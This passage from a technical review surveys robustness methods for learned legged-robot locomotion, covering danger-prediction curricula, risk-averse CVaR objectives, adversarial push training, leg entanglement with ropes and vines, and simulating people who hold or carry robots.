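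Waiting for failures is inefficient when they are rare. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate network to predict danger, without changing the robot's reward. Danger here includes tilts beyond 60 degrees, legs folded too close to the body, and contact with the thighs or shanks. For each state, the network predicts 32 possible amounts of future danger, from low to high, and the program averages the two highest to get a score. Terrain with high scores then comes up more often in training. The program also saves random events, such as pushes, from recent episodes and repeats those from dangerous episodes more often.

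In simulation, the failure rate on a mix weighted toward harder terrain was 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The results on real robots are more convincing. On a staircase, a robot hit its shanks in 33 of 50 trials with the standard policy and in none with the new one. The standard policy completed 49 of the 50 trials, so a developer who looked only at completion would have missed the problem.

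In a second real-world test, ANYmal D crossed a step 25 cm high. The new method reduced crossings with shank contact to 11 in 100, from 29 with the alternative that did best in simulation. But the feet scuffed the step 29 times per 100 crossings, up from 14. The danger score did not include foot contact, so training was not aimed at reducing it.

### Risk-averse objectives

Developers can also leave the sampling alone and change what the policy maximizes. At the extreme, they could maximize the reward in the single worst condition, but one impossible condition would then dominate training. Conditional value at risk is a compromise. It is the average reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, for example the worst 5%. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, define it as

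$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\eta - \frac{(\eta - R)^{+}}{\alpha}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward of an episode, $\eta$ is a threshold, and $(\eta - R)^{+}$ is how far the reward falls short of the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. "Sup" means choosing the threshold that gives the highest value. That threshold is the reward that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest.

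If 999 of 1,000 episodes earn 1 and one earns 0, the ordinary average is 0.999. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the best threshold is 1 and the formula gives 1 - 0.001/0.05 = 0.98. The single failure lowers this result by 2% instead of 0.1% because it is one of the worst 50 episodes rather than one of 1,000. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the result would be 0, but it would depend on a single episode and so be a very noisy training signal.

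Zeng and Dixit still maximize the average, but they require the conditional value at risk to stay above a limit that rises as the policy improves. They trained policies on simulated flat ground and tested them on a real Unitree Go2:

| Test on the real robot | Ordinary training | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat ground, average time | 12 s | 15 s | 18 s |
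| Ramp, success | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| Turf over hidden soft cones, success | 55% | 60% | 85% |

Zeng and Dixit report success rates from 15 trials per test, but most of the rates don't correspond to a whole number of successes, so they must be approximate. Still, both risk-averse policies did better than the ordinary one on unfamiliar ground. The most cautious policy was also the slowest, and at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second it sometimes stopped moving forward. In simulation, ordinary training gave the best results in two of the eight altered settings, including a 20-degree slope.

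No value of $\alpha$ was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit had the robot try several policies and keep the one that earned the most reward. This took under two minutes on flat ground and on the ramp. This search would work poorly when someone picks up the robot, because the robot would have to try unsuitable policies while being held.

A risk-averse objective gives more weight to bad episodes, but only to those that occur in training. If a combination of six bad values never comes up, it affects neither the conditional value at risk nor the average.

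### Training an adversary to cause falls

A more active approach is to train a second network, an adversary, to make the robot fail. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, did this for the four-legged ANYmal. In their first experiment, the adversary received the same readings as the walking policy and could push the body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis. It learned by the same trial-and-error algorithm as the policy, with the objective

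$$\max_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda\prod_i \lVert \theta_{\text{adv}}^{i}\rVert_\infty$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ is 1 as long as the robot has not failed, so the adversary loses a point at every step and does best by bringing the robot down quickly. The auxiliary reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ increases when the adversary tilts the robot, shakes it or overloads its motors, which gives the adversary something to learn from before it first makes the robot fail. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, penalizes large weights $\theta_{\text{adv}}^{i}$ in each layer $i$ of the adversary's network. Without it, the forces jumped from one extreme to the other, which real disturbances rarely do.

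Shi and colleagues tried a simpler objective, training the adversary to minimize the policy's reward. The adversary learned to make the robot track its commands badly without making it fall.

They then compared the adversary with four standard push tests, which used steady forces, random forces, maximum forces in random directions, and short impacts. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary caused one every time with forces in the same range. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also had five minutes each to make the simulated robot fall by pushing it with a joystick and changing its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, the fastest in an average of 4.0 seconds. An adversary with similar restrictions took 1.4 seconds.

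A rough calculation shows why random tests can miss such failures. The restricted adversary could change its output five times a second, so it made about seven choices before the fall. If each push had to point into one particular eighth of the circle, random pushes would get all seven right about once in $8^7$ (2.1 million) attempts. Many different sequences probably work, so the real odds are better, but the timing and order of pushes add far more combinations than their size alone.

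This first policy was trained without random pushes, so Shi and colleagues trained another with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The new policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary with the same force limit still made it fall.

They also attacked a much stronger policy, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could alter the walking command by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the measured tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. It failed when limited to one of these methods but succeeded with any two. The combination of altered commands and false orientation readings also worked on the real robot on flat ground, but not when the orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees. The robot's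 real orientation errors reach almost 3 degrees even indoors, so it might encounter errors as large as those in the attack, although the exact sequence may be very unlikely.

To make use of these failures, Shi and colleagues continued to train the policy, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary 5% of the time. They kept the share low because frequent attacks can make a policy too cautious. After this training, a new adversary could not make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

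### Newer adversaries

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, extended this to the Unitree G1. Their adversary also chooses when to attack, and is penalized slightly for each step on which it does, so it concentrates on moments when the robot is vulnerable, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. It can change the sensor readings, the terrain map, the policy's output, the motor gains and the torques, within the same limits as the ordinary randomization. Training alternates between improving the adversary and improving the walking policy.

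A policy trained with ordinary randomization succeeded in 94.4% of simulated trials under random disturbances but in none under the adversary's. Both kinds of disturbance had the same limits, so the result confirms that a policy can do well on average across its ranges and still have serious weaknesses within them. The policy trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4% of trials under random disturbances and 95.7% under the adversary's.

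The improvement carried over to the real robot. In 20 trials on each type of ground, success rose from 45% to 85% on stairs, from 55% to 90% on slopes and from 80% to 95% on grass. Some of this gain could come from longer training, because the adversarial phase starts with a policy that can already walk. An adversary that attacked at every step made the policies so cautious that they did worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with ordinary randomization.

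Search is also useful for testing a finished policy. *ROBOGATE* (2026) points out that randomizing friction and mass in training does not show the developer how the resulting policy performs across those ranges. It concentrates its simulated tests near the boundary between success and failure to map which combinations are safe, instead of finding only the worst one. The methods it is compared with are mostly for robot arms, but a developer could map a walking policy's limits the same way.

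### What a search cannot find

An adversary can find only failures caused by the forces and events it is allowed to use. Shi and colleagues showed this with an adversary that could push only forward, backward and to one side. They trained the policy until it could resist these pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push to both sides. The robot fell again, mainly because of pushes in the direction the first adversary could not use. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their method, which can adjust only the conditions the developer has made available.

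An adversary can keep pushing on the torso and respond to the robot's movements, as a person gripping it does, but 100 newtons is only about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot, and a horizontal force cannot lift it. If the developer allowed an upward force as large as the robot's weight, the adversary would probably learn to throw the robot around, which would be a poor test of how it behaves when two people carry it carefully. Shi and colleagues stress that attacks must stay realistic to be informative, so someone has to decide what counts as a realistic way to carry a robot.

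The definition of failure also limits the search. A robot hanging from a hoist can't fall, so an adversary rewarded only for causing falls would miss the robot's violent kicking. By changing the adversary's reward, Shi and colleagues found other failures, including a leg hitting the body and a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. For a suspended robot, a developer could reward the adversary for fast leg movements or high torques, but only after thinking to test suspension.

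## Trapped and entangled legs, and how far training carries over

Policies sometimes cope with conditions missing from the simulator. Peng's robot arm kept pushing its puck with a packet of crisps stuck underneath, and four-legged robots trained only on rigid ground have walked through mud and snow. Other robots get stuck as soon as a vine catches a leg. Whether a policy copes depends on what it senses and how it learned to respond.

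### Why a policy can cope with something new

A robot without cameras has only proprioception and its own earlier commands to go on. The policy turns the last $N$ sets of these readings into an action:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_{t-N+1}, \dots, o_t)$$

The policy sends the same commands in any two situations that produce the same recent readings $o$. It therefore handles a new condition well if the readings resemble those from a training condition and the reaction it learned there also works in the new one. If the readings resemble nothing in training, the network is extrapolating, as it does when the robot is lying on the floor. The readings can also resemble those from training when the learned reaction is wrong for the new condition, and the policy then makes the situation worse.

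Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, provided unusually direct evidence for this. They trained a policy for the four-legged ANYmal with no cameras and a two-second memory. They then trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct things the robot can't measure, such as friction and outside forces, from the policy's internal signals. The decoder had no effect on how the robot walked.

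On a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction dropped as soon as the first foot slipped. It recovered about two seconds after the robot was back on normal ground, roughly the length of the policy's memory. The decoder output a downward force on the body when the robot carried a 10 kg load, and a force against the direction of travel in dense vegetation. Training had included outside forces on the body, but no loads or plants. The policy apparently treated both like the forces in training, and pushing harder against a plant works as long as the plant bends or breaks.

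The robot never failed in the forest tests, although it slowed to 0.25 metres per second in vegetation, compared with 0.45 on moss. Carrying a load equal to 22.7% of its weight, it climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm. A conventional controller could not climb any steps with the same load.

Memory helped the robot stay on course under lasting forces. In simulation, Lee and colleagues pushed the robot sideways with 50 newtons for five seconds. The policy with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than one that received only one time step.

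### A foot caught behind a step

The same policy also freed trapped feet. When a front foot hit the side of a 16.8 cm step, the robot lifted it higher on the next swing and got over the step. On flat ground, the left and right front feet rose at most 12.9 and 13.6 cm, so neither would have cleared the step. After getting caught, they rose as high as 22.5 and 18.5 cm. The hind feet also rose higher once the front legs were on the step.

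Lee and colleagues stress that they did not specify this reflex in any way, but it could have come from their training. One of the simulated terrains consisted of square blocks with random heights, from zero up to a maximum that varied between 5 and 30 cm. According to the paper's supplement, the policy experiences "foot-trapping" on this terrain.

The policy learned in two stages. In the first, a teacher policy learned by trial and error, using information that a real robot lacks, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot and whether the feet, shins or thighs were touching anything. Part of its reward was the share of swinging feet that were higher than all of the surrounding points. The teacher could therefore detect a block from the ground heights and was rewarded for lifting a foot over it.

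A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only the robot's own sensors. It could not see the block, so a collision was the best evidence of one. To match the teacher after a collision, it had to lift the foot higher. An analysis of the finished policy supports this account. More than a second after the foot hit the step, the commanded foot height still depended strongly on the leg's readings from the moment of impact.

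The result is good evidence that training can produce a reaction nobody designed. It is weaker evidence about conditions not sampled in training, because simulated feet had caught on blocks like this one. The policy also reacted when an obstacle hit the middle of a shin, which a hand-written reflex triggered by foot contact would have missed. But tall blocks can hit shins too, so the policy may also have encountered this in training.

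### Random forces and an unfamiliar arm

A developer can try to prepare a robot for more situations by training with forces that have no particular cause. Campanaro and colleagues, whose method replaces most randomization ranges with random joint torques, compared two ways of doing this. The earlier method, random force injection, draws a new torque at every control step. Their addition draws one torque per joint at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. In both methods, the simulator adds the random torque to the one the joint's controller produces.

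Torques that change at every step largely cancel out within a fraction of a second. A constant torque $\tau_{\text{random}}$ shifts the angle at which the joint settles by $\tau_{\text{random}}/K_p$, where $K_p$ is the controller's spring gain. With the gain of 80 used for ANYmal C, an offset of 20 newton metres shifts the angle by 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. A heavy load also makes the legs settle away from their target angles, so training a policy to walk with such offsets is similar to training it to carry a load.

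To test this, Campanaro and colleagues mounted a robotic arm, which none of the policies had trained with, on the simulated robot's back. They varied the mass of the body from 22 to 65 kg, compared with 27 kg in training, and had the robot climb stairs. A trial succeeded if the robot moved 2.5 metres forward within eight seconds without falling. Their combined method, which applied changing torques to half of the training robots and constant torques to the other half, improved success by 61% over random force injection alone ("roughly 62%" in the paper's results section).

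The paper doesn't specify whether the 61% increase is relative or in percentage points, but its other figures suggest percentage points. Without the arm, the combined method was 53% better than random force injection, while a third variant was 41% better than random force injection and 12% worse than the combined method. The difference between 53 and 41 is exactly 12, whereas relative figures would make the third variant only about 8% worse than the combined method (1.41/1.53 is 0.92). If the 61% is also in percentage points, random force injection succeeded in at most 39% of trials with the arm.

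The improvement is large, and it comes from a disturbance that lasts, as it would if something were holding the leg. But an arm on the robot's back is still a load, and a constant torque differs from the pull of a rope, which changes as the leg moves.

### Training with obstacles that catch the legs

*RMA* (2021) describes a method that adapts a four-legged robot's walking to conditions estimated from recent readings, and reports occasional failures when rocks obstructed several legs. Developers can also simulate the obstacles themselves. In *Robust Robot Walker* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained the Unitree A1 specifically for small obstacles that cameras often miss. They simulated horizontal bars 5 to 25 cm high, pits 5 to 30 cm wide and groups of thin upright poles. The robot could detect them only by touch.

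The robot learned a different reaction to each type of obstacle. It pulled its front legs back after hitting a bar, propped itself on three legs to lift the fourth out of a pit, and sidestepped poles. On a simulated 60-metre course with 10 bars, 50 poles and 10 pits, 93.4% of 1,000 robots reached the end within five minutes. On separate courses with three times as many obstacles of one kind, the success rates were 94.1% for bars, 90.2% for pits and 70.2% for poles.

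Three other methods, including RMA, scored 0% on the mixed course, but this doesn't show what happens without obstacle training, because Zhu and colleagues retrained RMA and one other on the same obstacles, keeping their original rewards and random walking commands. They don't mention retraining the third, so it may have lacked obstacle training, but it differed in other ways too. Zhu and colleagues' own method also scored 0% when it received speed commands instead of a goal to reach, yet on the real robot that version was "not much worse" than the full one. The long simulated course probably exaggerates the differences, because a robot that gets stuck once can fail the whole run.

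One version of the policy, which represented each collision as a yes or no, also reacted to obstacles that weren't there. When the real robot stopped suddenly on flat ground, the estimated collision signal jumped. If the operator then made the robot walk backward, it reacted as it had learned to react to an obstacle in training, and could fall over. Using the estimated strength of each contact instead of a yes or no reduced the problem.

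Backing away from an obstacle may also need its own reward. In *PPL* (2025), Ma, Xu and colleagues trained a Unitree Go2 to move through low tunnels without using cameras. They rewarded the robot for moving against its commanded direction after its head, body or hips hit something and it got stuck. Rewarding it only for following commands would discourage that movement.

How far such training carries over depends on how the obstacle holds the robot. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to get up from under a plate. They also tested two earlier get-up policies, HoST and HumanUP, which had been trained with nothing overhead. On open simulated ground, both succeeded in about 98% of trials. Under loose plates, HoST still succeeded in 81% and HumanUP in 74%, probably because standing up pushes a loose plate aside. Under a plate that could move only up and down,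 their success rates fell to 60% and 34%, while the new policy succeeded in 88.5% of trials.

Lu and colleagues then put the real robot under objects that differed from the single plates in its training:

| Obstacle | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Single movable board, the closest to training | 10 of 13 |
| Table | 27 of 35 |
| Equipment case | 12 of 16 |
| Long wooden box | 12 of 14 |
| Block with loose planks | 8 of 10 |
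| Pile of timber | 19 of 33 |
| Board and ladder | 7 of 29 |

The robot did as well under a table as under a board, although it could neither lift nor slide the table, because rolling out past the edge works for both. The ladder was different because it could hook a limb. When the robot pushed up, the movement that frees it from a plate, an arm sometimes slipped between the rungs. A rung then caught its forearm as it tried to stand, and the robot either lifted the ladder or stalled with its shoulder and elbow stuck.

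### Why a loop of rope is different from a step

A step blocks a foot in one direction and leaves it free to move up or back. Once the foot is above the edge, the step exerts no force on it. A rope allows movement in every direction until it runs out of slack, then pulls back toward the point where it is fixed. A simple model of its tension is

$$T = k\,\max(0,\; d - L)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the foot to the fixed point, $L$ is the rope's slack length, and $k$ is its stiffness.

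Suppose a cord 25 cm long connects a foot to a root 20 cm behind it. When the foot rises 13 cm in a normal stride, it is $\sqrt{20^2 + 13^2} = 23.9$ cm from the root, and the cord stays slack. If the foot then catches on something and the policy commands a 22 cm lift, the foot would have to be 29.7 cm from the root, 4.7 cm more than the cord's length. If the cord has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, stretching it that far would take about 240 newtons, over half the weight of the ANYmal that Lee and colleagues used. The leg would probably stall first, or the body would tip.

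If the robot keeps walking, the pull gets stronger because the root falls further behind. If the cord forms a sliding loop around the leg, pulling also tightens the loop. The robot has to stop, move the foot back towards the root to slacken the cord, and then withdraw the leg.

A policy may not be able to tell a cord from a step at the moment of contact, because both stop a swinging leg short of its target. A policy trained only with steps might therefore respond to a cord by lifting the leg higher. This is an inference, but tests with real ropes suggest that high steps are a poor response. According to Popular Science's *Watch robot dogs train on obstacle courses to avoid tripping*, a four-legged robot quickly entangled itself in low-hanging ropes when it stepped high, but crossed smoothly when it retracted each leg as soon as it detected an obstacle.

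Yim, Ren and colleagues (2023) reported those tests in *Proprioception and reaction for walking among entanglements*. They designed the detection method and the reaction specifically for entanglement, instead of relying on a policy to discover them. The foot's timing and path determine whether the rope slides off, even though lifting and retracting a leg can look similar.

### Vines in a real forest

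In *ForEnt*, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) drove a Unitree Go2 with a learned trotting gait through about 1.7 km of woodland in Southampton and recorded 69 entrapments, or one every 25 metres. Thirty-three were trips over rigid obstacles such as logs, 21 were entanglements, and five happened when the robot sank into soft soil. In the other ten, the robot's body came to rest on a log or branch, which partly lifted its legs off the ground.

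Most entanglements happened when vegetation, often vines hidden under leaves, caught a knee as the leg swung. When the robot got stuck, the operator kept commanding it to walk forward for about three seconds before helping. Kirdwichai and Tarapore describe one entanglement in which the operator had to reverse the robot out of a vine. If the robot fell or was still stuck after 10 to 15 seconds, somebody lifted it and put it back on the path.

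These results are much worse than the perfect record of Lee and colleagues' policy in a forest, but the tests aren't comparable because Kirdwichai and Tarapore set out to collect failures. Their robot is also much lighter than a 44 kg ANYmal and has less ground clearance, so it could get caught on a vine that a heavier robot would tear. The rate is a useful warning about difficult woodland, though it would be misleading to treat it as an average for all forests.

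A separate detector could tell the robot when to stop pulling, but detection is also hard. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tested Yim and colleagues' method, which estimates external torques by comparing the legs' expected motion with their actual motion. It worked in some sequences with steady walking, but its true positive rate across the whole dataset was only 16.81%. The method assumes that the body moves smoothly, but a robot on rough ground jolts and tilts even when nothing is holding it.

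### Why flexible ropes are expensive to simulate

Training on vines and ropes would give a policy practice in freeing the robot's legs, but ropes take far more computation to simulate than blocks. A block is one rigid object that never moves, while the simulator has to divide a rope into many small pieces and calculate how each one moves, bends and pulls on its neighbours.

Suppose a simulator divides the 25 cm cord into 25 pieces of half a gram each. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 13 moving parts, so the cord nearly triples the number. Every piece can touch the leg, the ground or another piece, which makes 300 possible pairs within the cord alone. Thin cords also need short time steps. In a 2-millisecond step, a foot moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 mm, far enough to pass through a thin cord without the simulator detecting contact.

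Stiffness shortens the steps further. If the pieces are masses connected by springs, a simple simulation becomes unstable unless the time step satisfies

$$\Delta t \le \sqrt{\frac{m}{k_s}}$$

where $m$ is the mass of one piece and $k_s$ the stiffness of one spring. Dividing a spring into 25 parts makes each part 25 times as stiff, so $k_s$ is 125,000 newtons per metre. The limit is then 0.063 milliseconds. The physics simulation that Lu and colleagues used takes 500 steps a second, or one every 2 milliseconds. The cord would need about 32 times as many.

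Better algorithms can take longer steps but still require substantial computation. *Point It, Strike It* (2026), which trains a robot arm to hit targets with a rope, uses 6,000 small steps per simulated second and repeats its corrections 16 times in each step. At that rate, the 34 days of robot time in Rudin's training run would take about 18 billion steps.

A model that needs less compute may be too inaccurate. *SILO* (2026), on routing cables with robots, notes that simulators for soft objects usually trade speed for accuracy. It approximates a cable as a chain of rigid links to train at large scale. *DeformX* (2026) compared a chain of rigid capsules with a more detailed model of a bending rod on a rope-whipping task. Both gave small errors in simulation, but only the rod model transferred reliably to the real robot. Whipping is a demanding test, so a chain of links might still be good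 enough for a vine around a leg.

Computing time is becoming a weaker reason to leave ropes out of simulated training. *Point It, Strike It* runs 8,192 ropes in parallel and produces over a million trajectories an hour on one graphics processor, more than 20,000 times the rate of *DeformX*. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) reports that thread made of particles takes little computation to simulate, and that most of the computation goes to the soft tissue around it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (2026) compares training on 1,024 simulated flexible objects at once with a conventional set-up that handles four. But all of these programs were built for robot arms, so a developer would still have to add a walking robot and decide where the ropes lie, how they are fixed and when they break.

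Instead of simulating the rope, a developer could apply the tension formula directly to a foot, with a random anchor point, slack length and stiffness. This adds almost no computation, and the pull still grows as the foot moves away from the anchor. The method leaves out how a loop slides, wraps and snags, so a robot might learn to stop pulling without learning how to get free. It also does not reproduce a rope that holds up the whole robot, with its feet off the ground.

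## Why people holding or carrying a robot are hard to simulate

A person holding a robot is harder to simulate than a simple rope, because the person shifts their grip, leans, gets tired and reacts to what the robot does. A length and a stiffness describe the rope well enough for training. To train a policy for being held, a developer has to simulate at least some of the person's behavior and decide how the robot should respond.

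### Grips and holds

In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to hug people and help them stand up. They chose not to simulate a person's touch with a rigid hand that collides with the robot, although simulators already calculate collision forces. They argue that these forces are often noisy and confined to one spot, while a person's touch tends to move the shoulder, elbow and wrist together. Collisions also occur only when the robot happens to run into something, so many kinds of contact would hardly ever come up in training.

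They used simulated springs instead, and acknowledge that springs leave out friction and the slow give of human tissue. Friction determines when a grip fails. Suppose a person squeezes the robot's forearm from two sides with 50 newtons each, and the coefficient of friction between skin and plastic is 0.5. The hand can then pull along the arm with at most 2 × 0.5 × 50 = 50 newtons. If the robot pulls harder, the hand slides and the person probably grabs again somewhere else, whereas a simulated spring would stay attached and pull harder as it stretched.

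There are also many ways to hold a robot. Lu and colleagues apply forces at the shoulders, elbows and hands, six points that allow 2⁶ - 1 = 63 combinations. Their main text describes nine of these: all six points, the three points on either arm, or any single point. The appendix describes the single-point group more loosely, as a random subset. People carrying a robot might also hold it around the waist, under the knees or by the feet. With 12 points there are 4,095 combinations, and the forces in each can vary in direction, strength and timing.

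Recordings could show which holds people use, but they are hard to get. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) describes real data on physical contact between people and robots as costly and safety-critical, even though its robot only helps people out of chairs. Recording people as they struggle with a 35 kg machine would be more dangerous.

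Lu and colleagues used about 25 hours of recorded human movement, including people interacting with each other and with objects. But the simulated forces on the robot's shoulders stayed small because the recorded movements varied too little there. Motion recordings also contain positions but not forces, so they may look alike whether a person guides an arm gently or wrenches it along the same path.

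### People who react

If a robot kicks while someone is holding it, the person may tighten their grip, step back or let go. Each reaction changes the force on the robot and therefore what the robot does next.

Suppose a person holds the robot's arm like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre. When the robot moves its arm 10 cm away, the pull increases by 50 newtons. If the movement startles the person into letting go, the pull drops to zero. The same movement can increase or decrease the force, depending on how the person reacts. Replaying a recorded force would capture neither reaction, because the recorded force doesn't depend on what the robot does.

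Simulating the person's whole body would allow such reactions but require more computation. The simulated person that Ban and colleagues use has 31 movable joint axes, compared with 29 in a common version of the G1, so adding one person roughly doubles the number of joints and adding two roughly triples it. The developer also has to train a separate policy for each person first. Still, limbs are much larger and heavier than the pieces of a thin cord, so they shouldn't need such short time steps, and computation is probably a smaller obstacle here than for ropes.

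### What a held robot should do

Even with a perfect simulated person, training would still need a reward, and writing one requires deciding what the robot should do when someone holds or carries it. It could yield, keep its balance, continue its task or switch off.

How a robot should respond to being held or touched depends on the reason for the contact. It should yield to a person who leads it by the hand. If the person is only steadying it on a step, it should keep balancing, because it could fall on them if it goes limp. If someone brushes against its arm, it can continue its task. Once two people have lifted it, it should probably stop moving its legs, perhaps by switching to damping mode, in which the motors only resist motion. People who grab a malfunctioning robot, as happened in a restaurant, also want it to stop, but the forces on its arms may resemble those from someone leading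 it.

Adding a realistic person to the simulation while keeping the usual reward would teach the robot to drag people, a choice the developer may not notice making. In Rudin and colleagues' program, for example, the main reward term depends on how closely the robot follows its commanded velocity. If the command is 1 metre per second, the term is 0.018 when a person holds the robot still and 0.37, or 20 times as much, when the robot drags the person along at half a metre per second.

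In *FACET*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about existing controllers, calling their response to human intervention "either stiff or unspecified". Their method and several others let the operator set how far the robot gives way. This makes it possible to write the reward, but someone still has to choose the setting. In *SoftMimic*, Margolis, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave that choice to future work. They expect a robot to need high stiffness for lifting a heavy box and low stiffness for handing something to a person.

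Yielding also conflicts with the usual termination rules for motion tracking, because a robot that yields to a strong pull must leave the recorded movement. Margolis and colleagues avoid this conflict by calculating in advance where the robot should be while someone pulls on it and measuring its error from that position.

### What the robot can feel

Even if the developer has decided on a response for each situation, the policy still has to identify the situation, usually from proprioception alone. Most legged robots have no sensors that measure outside forces on the body.

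Lifting a robot can affect the load on its legs in the same way as reducing its weight. If someone lifts the torso of a stationary 35 kg robot with 50 newtons, its legs carry 343 - 50 = 293 newtons, the same as if the robot weighed 29.9 kg and nobody were touching it. Similarly, pressing down on the robot has the same effect as adding a load. The cases differ only when the robot accelerates, because a hand doesn't change its mass. If the body accelerates upward at 1 metre per second squared, the legs push with 328 newtons when a person is still lifting with 50 newtons, and with 323 newtons when the robot is lighter. That 5-newton difference is close to the 4 newtons of average noise that Margolis and colleagues found in a learned estimate of outside force.

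When a person lifts one side of the robot, the sensor readings can at first resemble those from a foot slip, because both take weight off one leg and tilt the torso. The robot should step quickly after a slip, but the same step could hit the person holding it or pull the robot out of their hands. The readings soon diverge because only the slipping robot keeps falling, but a policy that waits for this difference may react too late to recover from a slip.

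These calculations are idealized, and memory should help. It apparently helped Lee and colleagues' policy distinguish low friction from a force on the body, but that policy had trained with both.

The right correction also depends on where the force acts. A force of 20 newtons on the hand, 20 cm from the elbow, produces a torque of 4 newton metres at the elbow. Halfway along the forearm, the same force produces only 2 newton metres. If the force acts there but the controller treats it as acting on the hand, the elbow will push back twice as hard as necessary, even if the force estimate is accurate. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, found that a network could estimate hand forces accurately from proprioception, but they conclude that calculating the right correction would still require a sensor to locate the contact.

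Xu and colleagues tested whether it helps to estimate the force explicitly. They gave one policy direct estimates of the outside forces and of the motion it should follow. In simulation, its position error was five times that of their standard policy, which learned to use a more general summary of recent readings. A policy can evidently respond to a force without first calculating it.

### Random forces on the hands

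The simplest way to represent a person in simulation is to apply forces to the robot without modeling the person's body. FALCON applies a force to each hand of a simulated humanoid. It trains two policies together, one for the legs and one for the arms, and both receive the same sensor readings. Under these forces, the leg policy has to follow walking commands and the arm policy has to keep the arms in their commanded pose.

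The program calculates how large each force can be before a joint reaches its torque limit:

$$-\tau^{\lim} \le \tau^{g} + J^{\top} f \le \tau^{\lim}, \qquad f_i^{\max} = \min_j \frac{\tau_j^{\lim} - \tau_j^{g}}{|J_{ji}| + \epsilon}$$

Here $f$ is the force on the hand, $\tau^{\lim}$ the torque limits of the arm's joints, and $\tau^{g}$ the torques the joints need to hold up the arm itself. $J_{ji}$ is the torque that one newton in direction $i$ puts on joint $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The arm's force limit in each direction is the lowest limit among its joints. For example, if a wrist joint can produce 5 newton metres, needs 1 to hold up the hand, and lies 20 cm from the line of the force, it limits the force in that direction to (5 - 1)/0.2 = 20 newtons.

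The program then draws a random force within these limits and scales it by a factor that grows during training. While the robot walks, the horizontal part of the force points against its direction of travel, as if someone were holding it back. The force acts at a random point between the wrist and the end of the hand, so the policy is trained with some uncertainty about where contact occurs.

Real G1 and Booster T1 humanoids trained this way carried loads, opened doors and pulled a cart with forces of up to 100 newtons. In simulation, the arms' tracking error under large forces was 0.36 with the torque limits and 0.61 without them.

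This method simulates a sustained pull from any direction. It leaves out most of what the person does in response, and Zhang and colleagues note that it covers neither twisting nor contact with other parts of the body. The torque limits also exclude any hold too strong for the arm to resist. That makes sense if the arm has to stay in place, since training on impossible tasks is wasteful. But people are often stronger than a robot's wrist, and a robot trained this way gets no practice at yielding to a hold it can't resist.

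### Following a virtual spring

FACET gives the robot something else to do when a force acts on it. Xu and colleagues reward a simulated robot for moving like an imaginary mass on a spring and damper:

$$m\,\ddot{x}_{\text{ref}} = K_p\,(x_{\text{des}} - x_{\text{ref}}) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{des}} - \dot{x}_{\text{ref}}) + f_{\text{ext}}$$

The mass $m$ is between 1 and 4 kg, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is its position, $x_{\text{des}}$ is the position the operator wants, and $f_{\text{ext}}$ is the outside force. $K_p$ sets the strength of the spring, and $K_d$ sets the strength of the damper. They resemble the joint gains in earlier sections but describe how the whole body should move.

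If the operator sets $K_p$ to zero, nothing pulls the robot back to a particular place. With $K_d$ = 4 and no commanded speed, a steady pull of 2 newtons should then move it at 2/4 = 0.5 metres per second. Xu and colleagues tried these settings on a real Unitree Go2, which followed a gentle pull on a string and started or stopped at the push of a fingertip. With a high $K_p$, which acts like a strong spring, the same policy pulled a 10 kg weight, about two-thirds of the robot's own weight, while the manufacturer's controller managed 2.5 kg. The operator can therefore make the robot yield or resist without retraining the policy.

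Training included steady forces lasting 1 to 4 seconds, brief pushes, and forces from a stiff spring attached to the body. The spring is the most similar to a person holding the robot, because its pull changes as the robot moves. Training took about an hour on a gaming laptop, so limited computing power is no reason to leave such forces out.

However, FACET's imaginary mass moves horizontally and turns but does not rise, so the robot yields only along the ground. The reward also penalizes any difference between the body's height and 35 cm. If a person lifted the simulated robot by 30 cm, the penalty would be 0.6 points per step, compared with a survival bonus of 1 point. The reward would therefore favor a policy that resists being picked up.

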